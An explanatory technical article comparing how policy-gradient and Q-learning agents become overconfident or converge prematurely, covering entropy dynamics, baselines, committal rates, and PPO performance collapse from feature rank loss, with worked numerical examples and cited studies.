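# Premature convergence and overconfidence in deep reinforcement learning: policy-gradient and Q-learning agents compared

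## What do the two kinds of agent learn, and where could confidence appear?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total of a numerical reward. Most of the standard algorithms come from two families. Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities with which the agent picks each action. Q-learning methods estimate how much reward each action will lead to, and the agent then picks the action with the highest estimate. In deep reinforcement learning, neural networks compute these probabilities or estimates. Agents of either family can be badly wrong without any sign of uncertainty in their output, but they go wrong in different ways.

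In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The four actions are do nothing, launch the ball, move left and move right. Suppose a policy-gradient agent has trained badly and now moves left with probability 0.97 on every screen. It usually misses the ball, and it tries the other actions too rarely to learn anything better. Suppose also that a Q-learning agent has trained well and scores highly. If we feed its network a screen of random static, which never appears in Breakout, the network still outputs four numbers, perhaps 4.21 for left, 4.07 for right and something lower for the other two. These numbers look no different from the ones it produces on a familiar screen, and the agent moves left.

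One could call both agents overconfident, but the word would mean something different each time. Seeing why takes some vocabulary.

### States, rewards and values

The usual model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment returns a reward r and moves to a new state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) trained a network on seven Atari games from raw pixels. The actions were the game's controls, and the reward was the change in score. A single frame does not show which way a ball is travelling, so the network took the last four frames together as input.

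What the agent tries to maximise is the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17.

A policy, π(a|s), is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value V(s) is the return that the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy. The Q-value Q(s,a) is the return that it can expect if it takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. The advantage is the difference between them:

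A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Advantage therefore compares an action with the agent's present habits, and the best available action does not enter into it except through those habits. Say that in some state moving left brings 1, moving right brings 2, and the other two actions bring nothing, while the policy gives left 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Then V = 0.97 + 0.02 = 0.99, and left has an advantage of +0.01 although right is twice as good. (Right has an advantage of +1.01, but the agent presses it once in a hundred times.)

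### Learning the policy itself

A policy network puts out a score h(s,a) for every action, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a|s) = exp h(s,a) / Σₐ′ exp h(s,a′)

Equal scores give equal probabilities, and no action ever gets a probability of exactly zero. Training moves the network's weights θ in whatever direction raises the expected return. The policy gradient theorem expresses that direction as an average over the states and actions that the agent meets in play, so that each step of play supplies one noisy sample of it. In its common form the update is:

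θ ← θ + η A(s,a) ∇ ln π(a|s)

Here η is the learning rate, and ∇ ln π(a|s) is the change in the weights that makes action a more likely in state s. A positive advantage raises that action's probability, and a negative one lowers it. The exact formula also discounts later steps. The theorem itself uses Q(s,a) instead of the advantage. Subtracting the same V(s) from every action's Q-value makes individual samples much less erratic, and it leaves the average direction unchanged because the probabilities always sum to one.

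Suppose the four Breakout actions start with equal scores, so each has probability 0.25. The agent moves left, the estimated advantage is +1, and η is 1, which is far larger than anyone would use in practice. If the four scores are the only parameters, the update raises the score for left by 0.75 and lowers each of the others by 0.25. This single good result nearly doubles the probability of moving left, to 0.475, and reduces each of the others to 0.175, even though the agent did not try them in this step.

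Practical algorithms extend this update. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) trains a critic alongside the policy. The critic learns V(s), and r + γV(s′) − V(s) estimates the advantage. Implementers commonly add a bonus for randomness in the policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) also trains a policy and a critic, but it limits each round of updates. Once the ratio between an action's new and old probability leaves a narrow band, pushing it further out no longer improves the training objective. A2C and PPO are on-policy, which means that they learn only from data that the current policy gathered. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is off-policy, so it can also learn from stored data that earlier versions of the policy gathered. It trains a network of Q-values alongside its policy and includes the policy's randomness in the objective it maximises.

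### Learning values and acting on them

Q-learning trains no separate policy. After every transition from s to s′ it corrects one estimate:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The first two terms in the bracket form the target, which includes the agent's own estimate for the next state. Training an estimate towards a target built from other estimates is called bootstrapping. Murphy's survey illustrates this with a toy world of three squares in a column, with a reward of 1 for stepping off the bottom, γ = 0.9, a learning rate of 1 and all estimates starting at zero. In the first episode the agent happens to reach the exit, and the value of moving down from the lowest square becomes 1. In the second episode the value for the middle square becomes 0.9, and in the third the value for the top square becomes 0.81. All three values are correct, but the upper two were each computed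 from the value for the square below, so an error in the lowest square's value would have spread upward in the same way.

Q-learning is off-policy because its target uses the highest estimated value among the next actions, whichever action the agent actually takes. Taking the maximum also favours estimates that happen to be too high, which causes overestimation bias. When a table stores a separate estimate for each state-action pair, the estimates provably converge to the true optimal values if the agent visits every pair infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks properly. Replacing the table with a neural network removes that guarantee.

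The deep Q-network, or DQN, of Mnih and colleagues replaces the table with a network that has one output per action. It stores the most recent million frames of experience in a replay memory and trains on random samples from it. They chose this because an agent trained only on fresh data could get stuck in a poor solution. If its best-looking action was to go left, it would collect mostly scenes from the left-hand side and then train on those. DQN as people now use it also computes its targets with a target network, a frozen copy of the main network that is updated at intervals, so that the targets stay stable between updates. To explore, the agent acts at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value, which is called an ε-greedy rule. Mnih and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million of ten million frames. Their agent beat every earlier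 approach on six of the seven games and a human expert on three.

### What "confidence" can refer to

People use "confidence" to mean an agent's concentration on one action, its prediction of future reward, or its knowledge of how much evidence supports either. Much of the confusion on the subject comes from mixing up these meanings.

Concentration is the easiest to measure. Policy entropy expresses how spread out the action probabilities are in a state:

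H = −Σₐ π(a|s) ln π(a|s)

Four equally likely actions have an entropy of ln 4, or 1.386 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of about 0.17 nats. A policy that always takes the same action in a state has zero entropy there. The single update above lowered the entropy from 1.386 to 1.27 nats.

A policy can have low entropy without being overconfident. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has at least one deterministic optimal policy, so an agent in a fully known environment may be right to have zero entropy in every state. In Breakout, for example, a good player should move left when the ball is dropping to its left. The agent that moves left on every screen went wrong by narrowing its choice before it had found anything better, which can't be detected from its entropy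 alone.

The rule about deterministic policies has exceptions. When the agent cannot see the whole state, a policy that randomises can do better than any fixed response to what it sees. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that incomplete knowledge of the environment has a similar effect. If the agent may be in any of several possible worlds, the best policy that looks only at the present state is generally a random one. Zero entropy therefore suits an agent that fully knows its environment, which an agent still in training rarely does.

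High entropy does not prove that an agent is uncertain either. Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022) observe in *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization* that a policy may split its probability between two actions because they are equally good. An entropy bonus in the training objective also changes the policy's entropy for reasons unrelated to what the agent has seen.

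Entropy is even less informative for an ε-greedy agent, because the programmer's schedule for ε sets how randomly the agent acts, however close its value estimates are. At ε = 0.1 with four actions, the action with the highest estimate has probability 0.925 and each of the others 0.025, which gives an entropy of 0.35 nats in every state, familiar or not. In a two-action example from Murphy's survey, an ε-greedy agent takes the action with the higher estimated reward 95 per cent of the time, whether the estimates are 4.90 and 5.10 or 1 and 9. A softmax over the same estimates would choose that action 55 per cent of the time in the first case and practically 100 per cent in the second.

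A prediction of future reward differs from concentration. It can be true or false, and one can check it against the returns that follow. The 4.21 in the Breakout example is a prediction of discounted return. Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training, so in their system it would mean about 4.21 scoring events, with later ones counting for less. The critics in A2C and PPO also predict return, so the two families are not perfectly separate, since an actor-critic agent can be both narrow in its choices and wrong in its predictions.

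The ordinary outputs don't show how much evidence supports them. Suppose one agent has seen a slot machine pay once and fail once, and another has seen it pay a thousand times and fail a thousand times. Both should estimate the chance of a win at 0.5. If an agent starts with a uniform probability distribution over the unknown chance and updates it, the standard deviation would be 0.22 in the first case and 0.011 in the second. An agent that stores only a point estimate has the same 0.5 in both cases.

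Plain DQN outputs a single number for each action, the mean Q-value, and Charpentier and colleagues note that it gives no estimate of uncertainty. Its errors can be called "confident" only because the agent acts on these point estimates as if they were certain. On the screen of static, left leads by 0.14, and the agent chooses it just as it would if the lead were 8.

The slot machine also illustrates two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more data reduces it, as when the standard deviation fell from 0.22 to 0.011. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment, and more data does not reduce it. After two thousand plays, the outcome of the next one is still as uncertain as a coin toss. The boundary between the two kinds depends on what one measures. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier,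 Gabor and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of predicting how far cars travel in a given time. If nobody records the cars' speed, the variation in distance is aleatoric, and data from more cars will not explain it. If the data include speed but every car so far has driven at the same speed, uncertainty about faster cars is epistemic.

Epistemic uncertainty should be high in out-of-distribution (OOD) states, those unlike the ones the agent met in training. Sedlmeier and colleagues describe the danger of silent failures in these states, where a wrong prediction leads to a bad action without warning. Which states count as OOD depends on the algorithm as well as the environment. Bykovets and colleagues argue that only a narrow band of states along an on-policy agent's current paths remains in-distribution, because its networks train only on those states and forget what they learned earlier.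 An agent with a large replay memory continues to train on older states. For the policy-gradient agent that always moves left, the right-hand side of the Breakout screen may have become OOD, even if the agent spent its first hours of training there.

A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often their predictions come true, so that about 80 per cent of the predictions they make with 80 per cent confidence are right. Neither Breakout agent outputs a confidence that could be checked this way. The 0.97 is how often the policy-gradient agent will move left, not the probability that left is the best action. The Q-learning agent's 4.21 is a forecast with no range around it.

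## Why does a policy-gradient agent settle on one action too early, and can it recover?

Training still corrects the Breakout agent that moves left with probability 0.97, but very slowly. In the state where moving right brings 2 and moving left brings 1, the average policy-gradient update raises the probability of moving right by about eight millionths per unit of step size, because the agent rarely moves right.

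This is how premature convergence comes about: the agent settles on a behaviour that is not the best one available, with too little exploration left to correct it. It learns about each action in proportion to how often it takes it, and what it learns changes how often it takes the action next. The usual symptom is a plateau in reward. (A sudden fall in reward is a different event and can have other causes.)

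### How one update changes the entropy

Take a softmax policy in a single state, where each action has its own score h(a). The formula for policy entropy then gives the effect of a small change in one score:

∂H/∂h(a) = −π(a) [ln π(a) + H]

The average of ln π(a) under the policy is −H, so the bracket is the action's log-probability minus the average. It is positive if the action's probability is above e^(−H). Raising the score of such an action lowers the entropy, while raising the score of an action with probability below e^(−H) increases it.

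A real update changes every score at once. Multiplying each score's change Δh(a) by its effect and adding up gives, to first order:

ΔH ≈ −Σₐ π(a) [ln π(a) + H] Δh(a) = −Cov(ln π(a), Δh(a))

The covariance is taken over actions drawn from the policy. It is positive when the actions that are already likely receive the larger increases, and the policy's entropy then falls.

How large the increases are depends on the method. The plain policy gradient, averaged over the agent's own choices, changes each score by η π(a) A(a), where the factor π(a) appears because the agent takes action a that often. The natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how far the probabilities move, not by how far the parameters move. For a softmax policy with one score per action this cancels the factor π(a) and leaves η A(a). There are therefore two versions of the law:

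Plain gradient: ΔH ≈ −η Cov(ln π(a), π(a) A(a))

Natural gradient: ΔH ≈ −η Cov(ln π(a), A(a))

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made the law prominent through their work on language models in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. They credit the general covariance step to Liu (2025), and summarise the law as saying that a high advantage reduces entropy when the action is likely and increases it when the action is rare. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) builds its analysis from a smaller unit, the effect of changing one score on the other probabilities.

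### A case where the best action loses ground

Suppose a state offers three actions, X, Y and Z, and the agent already strongly prefers Y, the second best. The average reward under its policy is 0.73. The table shows one exact update with a step size of 1. An exact update uses the true average over all actions instead of a sample.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Probability before | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
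| Advantage | +0.27 | +0.07 | −0.73 |
| Change in score, plain gradient | +0.0135 | +0.0595 | −0.073 |
| Probability after, plain gradient | 0.048 | 0.863 | 0.089 |
| Change in score, natural gradient | +0.27 | +0.07 | −0.73 |
| Probability after, natural gradient | 0.064 | 0.889 | 0.047 |

X has almost four times the advantage of Y, but the agent takes Y seventeen times as often, so the plain gradient raises the score of Y much more. The score of X also rises, but its probability falls because softmax depends only on relative scores, and X's score rises by less than the policy-weighted average of 0.044. The update still improves expected reward, since most of the probability Y gains comes from Z. The covariance formula predicts that entropy will fall from 0.518 nats at a rate of 0.029 per unit of step size, and the actual step lowers it to 0.489.

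The natural gradient raises the probability of X. It also lowers the entropy further than the plain gradient does, to 0.424, because it takes probability away from Z faster. Entropy can therefore fall whether the best action is becoming more or less likely.

With exact updates, the plain gradient corrects its own mistake. Y's advantage is positive only because Z lowers the average, and it turns negative once the probability of Z falls below a quarter of that of X. If the plain updates continue at the same step size, the probability of X falls to about 0.037 after roughly thirty steps, then recovers and overtakes that of Y after about 160. Under the natural gradient, the gap between the scores of X and Y closes by 0.2 at every step, so X is ahead after fifteen. Around that point, X and Y are nearly level and the entropy has climbed back to about 0.69 nats. It then falls towards zero as the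 policy settles on X.

### Does the law hold in trained networks?

The largest tests come from language models. A language model can be treated as a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers give the model math or programming problems and reward it when a checker accepts the answer.

Cui and colleagues trained eleven base models from four families, with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, and did nothing to keep the entropy up. In every run the entropy dropped sharply at the start and went on falling towards zero. Accuracy rose quickly and then flattened. Averaged over runs of 2,400 gradient steps, 73 per cent of the loss of entropy and 76 per cent of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200. They found that a curve with only two fitted coefficients described each run:

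R = −a e^H + b

R is accuracy on validation problems, and e^H is the effective number of options, which is 4 for four equally likely actions. In this fit, accuracy rises linearly as the effective number of options per token falls towards one. Accuracy would be b − a at zero entropy, which Cui and colleagues interpret as a ceiling that could be predicted early in training. In their account, the model gains reward by using up entropy, so the gains stop when the entropy runs out.

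A good fit between entropy and accuracy is weak evidence that the agent gains accuracy by losing entropy. Both change quickly at first and slowly afterwards, and two curves of that shape will often fit each other well even if neither affects the other. A better test is to keep entropy high and see whether accuracy still improves.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model with an adjustable bonus that kept its entropy near its value before training, about 0.37. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of problems from an American school competition, continued to rise and passed that of a run without the bonus. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the run without the bonus ended with an entropy of 0.018 and an average accuracy of 45.0 per cent, and the run with it ended at 0.309 and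 45.4 per cent. This counts against the idea that a model must give up entropy to improve, though *Clip-Low Increases Entropy* (2025) describes the question as still under debate. Strictly, the result does not contradict the fitted curve, which Cui and colleagues claim only for training without intervention. They too report better results when they restrain the loss of entropy.

Evidence for the covariance law is also mixed. Cui and colleagues report that the measured covariance matched the changes in entropy and stayed mostly positive during training, which would explain the steady decline in entropy. Jin and colleagues recorded both versions of the covariance in five training set-ups. They compared them with the measured changes in entropy using rank correlation, which measures only whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together, and found that the correlations were generally small.

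They suspect the optimiser is the cause. The derivation assumes plain stochastic gradient descent, but developers normally train language models with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step using running averages of past gradients. The derivation also treats each score as a separate parameter, but in a network, an update made for one piece of text also shifts the scores for others.

Neither problem affects the first half of the law, that ΔH is approximately −Cov(ln π, Δh). This follows from the definition of entropy and holds for small changes in the scores, whatever causes them. The assumption that each score moves in proportion to its advantage is doubtful.

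The evidence better supports the rougher claim that rewarding likely actions narrows a policy. Jin and colleagues trained one copy of the model only on tokens with zero or positive advantage and another only on tokens with zero or negative advantage. The first ended with an entropy of 0.015 and the second with 0.884. A model mostly samples tokens that already have high probability, so rewarding them concentrates the policy further, while penalising them shifts probability to the alternatives.

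### When the agent learns only from its own samples

According to an argument on the forum LessWrong, the update equation causes this narrowing, which people there call mode collapse. As long as an action is better than the policy's average, its advantage is positive, so each repetition raises its score again, and the equation has no point at which these increases stop. If one action gives a reward of 1.0 and the other 0.9, the policy ends up taking the first every time.

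With exact updates, a policy-gradient agent choosing between two actions can only concentrate on the better one, because the worse one always has a negative advantage. For exact updates, then, it seems right to treat premature convergence as the known exploration problem: always taking the better action is correct, and the harm comes only from settling before finding out which one it is. When the agent learns from samples, however, the details of the update equation matter a great deal, including some that don't change the average update.

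The baseline is the number that the agent subtracts from a reward before using it to update its policy. In actor-critic methods, it is the critic's estimate of V(s). The baseline is usually meant to reduce noise, but *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed that it can also determine which policy the agent ends up with. The paper mainly studies bandits, which are problems with a single state where each action, or arm, gives a reward and ends the episode.

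In one experiment by Chung and colleagues, the good arm gave a reward of 1, the bad arm gave 0 and the baseline was −1. Subtracting the baseline turns the rewards into 2 and 1, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat whichever arm it pulls. They ran the sampled natural gradient 100 times for 200 steps at each of three step sizes, and it settled on the bad arm in 5, 14 and 22 per cent of runs as the step size increased. They call this behaviour committal. A high baseline has the opposite effect, because most rewards then fall below it and the agent becomes less likely to repeat what it just did.

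To show that noise was not the explanation, Chung and colleagues compared pairs of baselines that gave gradient estimates the same variance, one above and one below the minimum-variance baseline. They used a three-armed bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the policy initially chose the best arm with a probability of about 0.006. All fifteen runs reached the best arm when the baseline was 0.5 above the minimum-variance one, but some settled on the 0.7 arm when it was 0.5 below. Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline also failed to reach the best arm. Chung and colleagues also proved that there is a three-armed bandit in which the minimum-variance baseline can lead to an inferior arm, while a noisier baseline reaches the best arm with probability 1.

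Using the true value V(s) as the baseline worked in all fifteen runs, though sometimes slowly. That is encouraging for actor-critic methods, but a real critic has to learn V(s) while the policy is changing. In a game where all rewards are positive, a new critic that predicts roughly zero is a low baseline.

### How a run can get stuck for good

We can calculate exactly how often this happens in a small case. Suppose an agent chooses between two arms, each with probability 0.5 at the start. The worse arm gives a reward of 0.5, the step size is 1 and there is no baseline. The sampled natural gradient adds r/π(a) to the score of the arm the agent just pulled and leaves the other score unchanged. Dividing by π(a) keeps the average update correct, since an arm that the agent rarely pulls gets rare but large updates.

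Say the first pull happens to be the worse arm. Its score rises by 0.5/0.5 = 1, which lifts its probability to 0.73. If the agent pulls it again, the score rises by 0.5/0.73 = 0.68 and the probability goes to 0.84, then to 0.91 and 0.94. The score gains at least 0.5 on every pull, however certain the policy has become, so the chance of pulling the better arm shrinks exponentially. The probability that the agent never pulls it at all is the product of all these numbers:

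0.5 × 0.73 × 0.84 × 0.91 × 0.94 × … ≈ 0.24

About 24 per cent of runs therefore never try the better arm, even if they go on forever. The size of the better arm's reward doesn't matter, because these agents never receive it. The share of runs that end up on the worse arm is at least this high, since an agent may also try the better arm once or twice and still settle on the worse one.

The outcome is different under the plain gradient, where pulling the worse arm widens the gap between the two scores by 1 − π(a). This amount shrinks as the policy becomes more certain. The table shows the share of runs that have not yet tried the better arm.

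| Pulls so far | Natural gradient | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 30.8% | 22.0% |
| 10 | 24.4% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 24.2% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 24.2% | 0.06% |

Mei, Dai and colleagues turned this contrast into a general theory in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021). They define the committal rate κ to measure how fast a policy concentrates on an action a when the agent takes a at every step. It is the largest power α (formally the supremum, which can be infinite) for which the remaining probability, 1 − π(a), shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^α, where t is the number of steps. The sampled natural gradient has an infinite committal rate because the remaining probability shrinks exponentially. The plain softmax gradient has a rate of 1.

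A committal rate of 1 is also the dividing line. If the chance of trying another action falls like 1/t, the chances add up without limit (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), and the agent is certain to try one eventually. If it falls like 1/t², the sum is finite, and there is a positive probability that the agent never tries another action. Mei and colleagues proved that a method can be sure of reaching the best action only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every inferior action, and that the sampled natural gradient has a positive probability of settling permanently on any action, including the worst.

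A low committal rate is necessary but not sufficient for learning the best action. An algorithm that never changes its policy has a committal rate of zero and learns nothing. If the baseline is above the best available reward, the natural gradient makes every action less likely after the agent takes it, so its committal rate is also zero and the policy never converges.

With exact gradients, the natural gradient closes the gap to the best policy exponentially fast, while the plain gradient closes it only in proportion to 1/t. With sampled gradients, the ranking reverses because the natural gradient can fail to find the best policy. Mei and colleagues show that any method that commits as readily to some inferior action as to the best one faces a trade-off of this kind. It can be certain to find the best action or have a chance of converging faster than 1/t, but not both. A baseline chosen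 with advance knowledge of the best reward and its lead over the next would avoid the trade-off, but that information is most of what the agent has to learn.

They offer this to explain why the same algorithm with the same settings can succeed or fail depending on its random seed. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and its successor PPO both grew out of the natural gradient, and on this account some seeds fail because these methods are fast. It then makes sense to run several copies and keep the best one. If each run has an independent one-in-four chance of failing, five runs will all fail about one time in a thousand.

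The explanation is plausible but unproven for PPO as people use it. The theorems analyse a simpler update, whereas PPO has a critic, limits how much each round of updates can change the policy, and often includes an entropy bonus. The theorems also assume that a given action always yields the same reward, which Mei and colleagues themselves call a significant limitation.

### What the convergence proofs promise

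Theoretical results for the plain gradient have become steadily more favourable. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proved in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* that, even with noisy rewards, the sampled softmax gradient converges to the best arm with probability 1, at a rate of 1/t, if the step size is constant and small enough. The method pulls every arm infinitely often, without an exploration bonus or a record of uncertainty, because its updates cannot reduce any arm's probability faster than 1/t.

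The earlier condition required a very small step size, below about 0.00007 for a four-armed test problem. *Small steps no more* (2025) removed this condition by proving convergence to the best arm for any constant step size, provided that no two arms have the same average reward.

The central step proves by contradiction that the agent cannot pull only one arm forever. Suppose that from some point on it did. The other arms' probabilities would then have a finite sum over all future steps. Each pull raises the favoured arm's score by an amount proportional to the probability left on the others, so its score could rise only by a finite amount. But if all the scores stay finite, every arm keeps at least some fixed probability, and the agent would go on pulling all of them, which contradicts the assumption. The rest of the proof shows that the agent cannot alternate forever among inferior arms.

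A plain policy-gradient agent in a bandit always recovers given unlimited time, but the simulations in *Small steps no more* show that recovery can be very slow. The four arms had average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, and each run lasted a million steps. At step sizes of 1 and 10, all ten runs converged quickly. At step size 100, one run in ten was still far from the best policy at the end, and at 1,000, three in ten were. Those runs had nearly all their probability on an inferior arm. Another run at step size 100 escaped after a long stretch of almost no progress, consistent with the theorem.

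A policy-gradient agent can recover only slowly, even with exact gradients. Suppose two actions give rewards of 1.0 and 0.8, and the step size is 1. If the probability of the better action has fallen to p, the plain gradient needs roughly 2.5/p steps to bring it back to one half. That is 25,000 steps at p = 0.0001 and 2.5 million at p = 0.000001. At p = 0.01 it is about 270 rather than 250, because smaller terms still count. An agent that has to sample the better action before it can learn from it will generally not recover faster.

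Problems with many states are even harder. If a reward lies behind three correct moves in a row, and the agent makes each with probability 0.01, it reaches the reward on average once in a million attempts. Mei and colleagues note in their 2021 paper that, even with exact gradients, the constant that governs how fast plain policy gradient converges can be exponentially small in the number of states.

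None of the proofs covers deep networks. They assume a table with a separate score for each action, so only the results of that action and its rivals can change its score. In a network, all states share the same weights, so training on frequently visited states can lower the probability of a good action in a rarely visited one. The 1/t floor on exploration also depends on the exact form of the softmax update, which optimisers such as AdamW change. Finally, real training stops after a fixed number of steps, so an agent that would need ten times as many to recover is, in practice, stuck.

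## Why does performance sometimes fall suddenly, and is lost entropy the cause?

An agent whose policy narrows too early usually plateaus, meaning that it stops improving but keeps earning the same reward. In a performance collapse, the agent's reward drops suddenly and stays low. People often explain the collapse as a consequence of the plateau. They argue that the policy runs out of entropy, the agent stops exploring, and its score eventually crashes because it has no other behaviour to fall back on.

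Narrowing alone need not reduce the agent's reward much. If the Breakout agent that moves left with probability 0.97 loses its remaining entropy, its expected return in the state where left brings 1 and right brings 2 falls only from 1.03 to 1.00. For its score to fall sharply, training must change what it does in states that it already handled well, and lost entropy does not explain that change.

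Plateaus can also have other causes. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) shows that PPO sometimes stalls because its sample-based estimates of the loss become poor proxies for the true objective, even when exploration, network capacity and optimisation are not the cause.

Performance can collapse after steady improvement, even on a task that never changes. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained PPO to make a simulated four-legged "ant" walk on a floor with constant friction. Performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps the ant was failing every episode, and it was still failing at 50 million. Along the way, most of the network's units went dormant, meaning they output little or nothing whatever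 the input.

### A collapse that ends in high entropy

The most detailed study of such collapses is *No Representation, No Trust*, by Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024). They trained PPO on six Atari games and on four simulated robots from the MuJoCo physics engine (an ant, a half-cheetah, a humanoid and a hopper), with five random seeds per setting. PPO makes several passes over each batch of experience, and they tried 4, 6 or 8 passes on Atari and 10, 15 or 20 on MuJoCo. More passes fit the network more closely to data that will be out of date for the next policy.

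They tracked the features, which are the outputs of the network's last hidden layer. On Atari this layer has 512 neurons, and the final layer computes the action scores from them. Three of their measures matter most here:

- **Feature rank** is the number of independent directions needed to capture 99 per cent of the variation in the features over a batch of states. At rank 1, the features of all states lie on a single line, so the final layer can tell states apart by one number only.
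- **Dead neurons** are those that put out zero for every state in the batch. (The Atari networks use ReLU neurons, which put out zero whenever their input is negative.)
- **Capacity loss** measures plasticity loss directly. The experimenters take a saved copy of the network, train it for a fixed time to imitate a randomly initialised network, and record the remaining error. A rising error means that the network is getting worse at learning new targets.

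The inputs to the feature neurons, or pre-activations, grew steadily in every game and task. Feature rank eventually declined in five of the six games and in seven of eight MuJoCo settings (each robot with two types of neuron). More passes sped up both changes. Performance collapsed in three of the six games and three of the four MuJoCo tasks. PPO also collapsed on the game Phoenix with the standard four passes when training ran for 200 million steps, so the extra passes only made the collapse happen sooner. Moalla and colleagues reproduced the effect with a second codebase to rule out a bug in their own.

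In the collapsed Atari agents, the policy's entropy was high. Nearly all the feature neurons had died, leaving the final layer with only its constant bias terms, so the network produced the same near-uniform action probabilities in every state. Moalla and colleagues therefore distinguish this failure from entropy collapse.

Breakout shows why average entropy can mislead. A good player almost always moves left when the ball drops on the left and right when it drops on the right, so its policy has low entropy in each state but varies a great deal between states. An agent that gives all four actions a probability of 0.25 on every screen would seem to be exploring well if judged only by its entropy, which is at the maximum, even though its policy doesn't vary between states.

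The critic did not cause the collapse on Phoenix, since its feature rank was still high when the policy failed. In most of the Atari and MuJoCo environments, the critic's rank fell only after the policy's performance had declined and rewards had become rarer. But on Gravitar, where rewards are sparse from the start, the critic's rank collapsed first.

### Why clipping does not prevent it

PPO uses clipping to limit each round of updates and prevent sudden changes of policy, but clipping applies to each sampled state separately and does not limit how an update for one state affects others. In the Atari runs, a sample stopped contributing to the gradient once its action's probability had changed by 10 per cent. Effects between states do little harm in a network with many active features, because updates for different states point in mostly unrelated directions. When the features collapse, those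 directions line up, so an update for one state can also change the policy in others.

Moalla and colleagues isolate the problem in a case with two states, x and y, and two actions. Only one feature neuron is still active, and it outputs 1 in x and 3 in y. Let d be the final layer's weight for the first action minus its weight for the second. The probability of the first action is then 1/(1 + e^(−d)) in x and 1/(1 + e^(−3d)) in y. Training starts at d = 0, so both probabilities are 0.5, and the first action has a positive advantage in both states. Clipping should stop each probability at 0.55.

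1. As d rises to 0.067, the probability in y reaches 0.55, and samples from y stop contributing.
2. The probability in x is only 0.517 at that point, so samples from x continue to push d upwards.
3. They stop when d reaches 0.20 and the probability in x is 0.55. By then the probability in y is 0.646, or 1.29 times its old value instead of 1.1 times.

If the advantages are negative, the same arithmetic lowers the probability in y to 0.354, which is 0.71 times its old value and below the limit of 0.9. If the advantages are positive and the feature is ten times as large in y as in x, the probability in y would rise to 1.76 times its old value. A feature can also have opposite signs in the two states, and then every update that makes the action more likely in one state makes it less likely in the other.

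The training runs fit this account. While the feature rank was high, Moalla and colleagues found no clear relation between feature quality and how far the probability ratios strayed beyond the clipping limits. Once the rank fell to single digits, the ratios fell far below the lower limit. In the MuJoCo runs, they diverged towards zero and infinity before the collapse. Changing the clipping limit did not reliably protect against collapse, since a steady change in the limit made it come sooner in some cases and later in others.

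Moalla and colleagues claim a causal link mainly for the period around the collapse, when poor features weaken the clipping and the unrestrained updates make the features worse. They leave open what causes the slow deterioration before it.

### Why the agent does not recover

A collapsed agent acts almost at random, so it still finds some good actions, but it can no longer learn in which states to take them. The gradient for each weight in the final layer is proportional to the feature it multiplies, so if all the features are zero, none of these weights change. A dead ReLU neuron also passes no gradient back to earlier layers. Only the final layer's biases can still change, and they have the same effect in every state. Training can therefore make the agent move left more often overall, but not specifically when the ball is on the left.

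In the runs that Moalla and colleagues examined individually, PPO's objective improved less and less with each batch as the policy lost its ability to distinguish states, and capacity loss rose sharply at the same time. They attribute the failure to lost plasticity. They note that lost entropy could also have explained the lack of improvement, because an agent that tries nothing new gets no new experience to learn from, but the entropy was high.

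### Remedies that act on the features

Their remedy, Proximal Feature Optimization (PFO), adds a penalty to PPO's loss:

L = E [ Σₜ ‖φ(sₜ) − φ_old(sₜ)‖² ]

Here φ(s) is the vector of pre-activations in state s, and φ_old(s) is the same vector computed by the policy that gathered the batch. Clipping restricts how far the output probabilities move, and PFO also restricts how far the features move. The penalty applies to the pre-activations because a dead neuron's output passes no gradient.

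On the Atari games Phoenix and NameThisGame, none of the 15 PFO runs per game collapsed. The networks had a higher feature rank, fewer dead neurons and a lower capacity loss, and the probability ratios stayed closer to their limits. Moalla and colleagues did not tune the strength of the penalty, which makes the result more convincing. However, the networks were small and had no normalisation layers or weight decay, and adding either might change the outcome.

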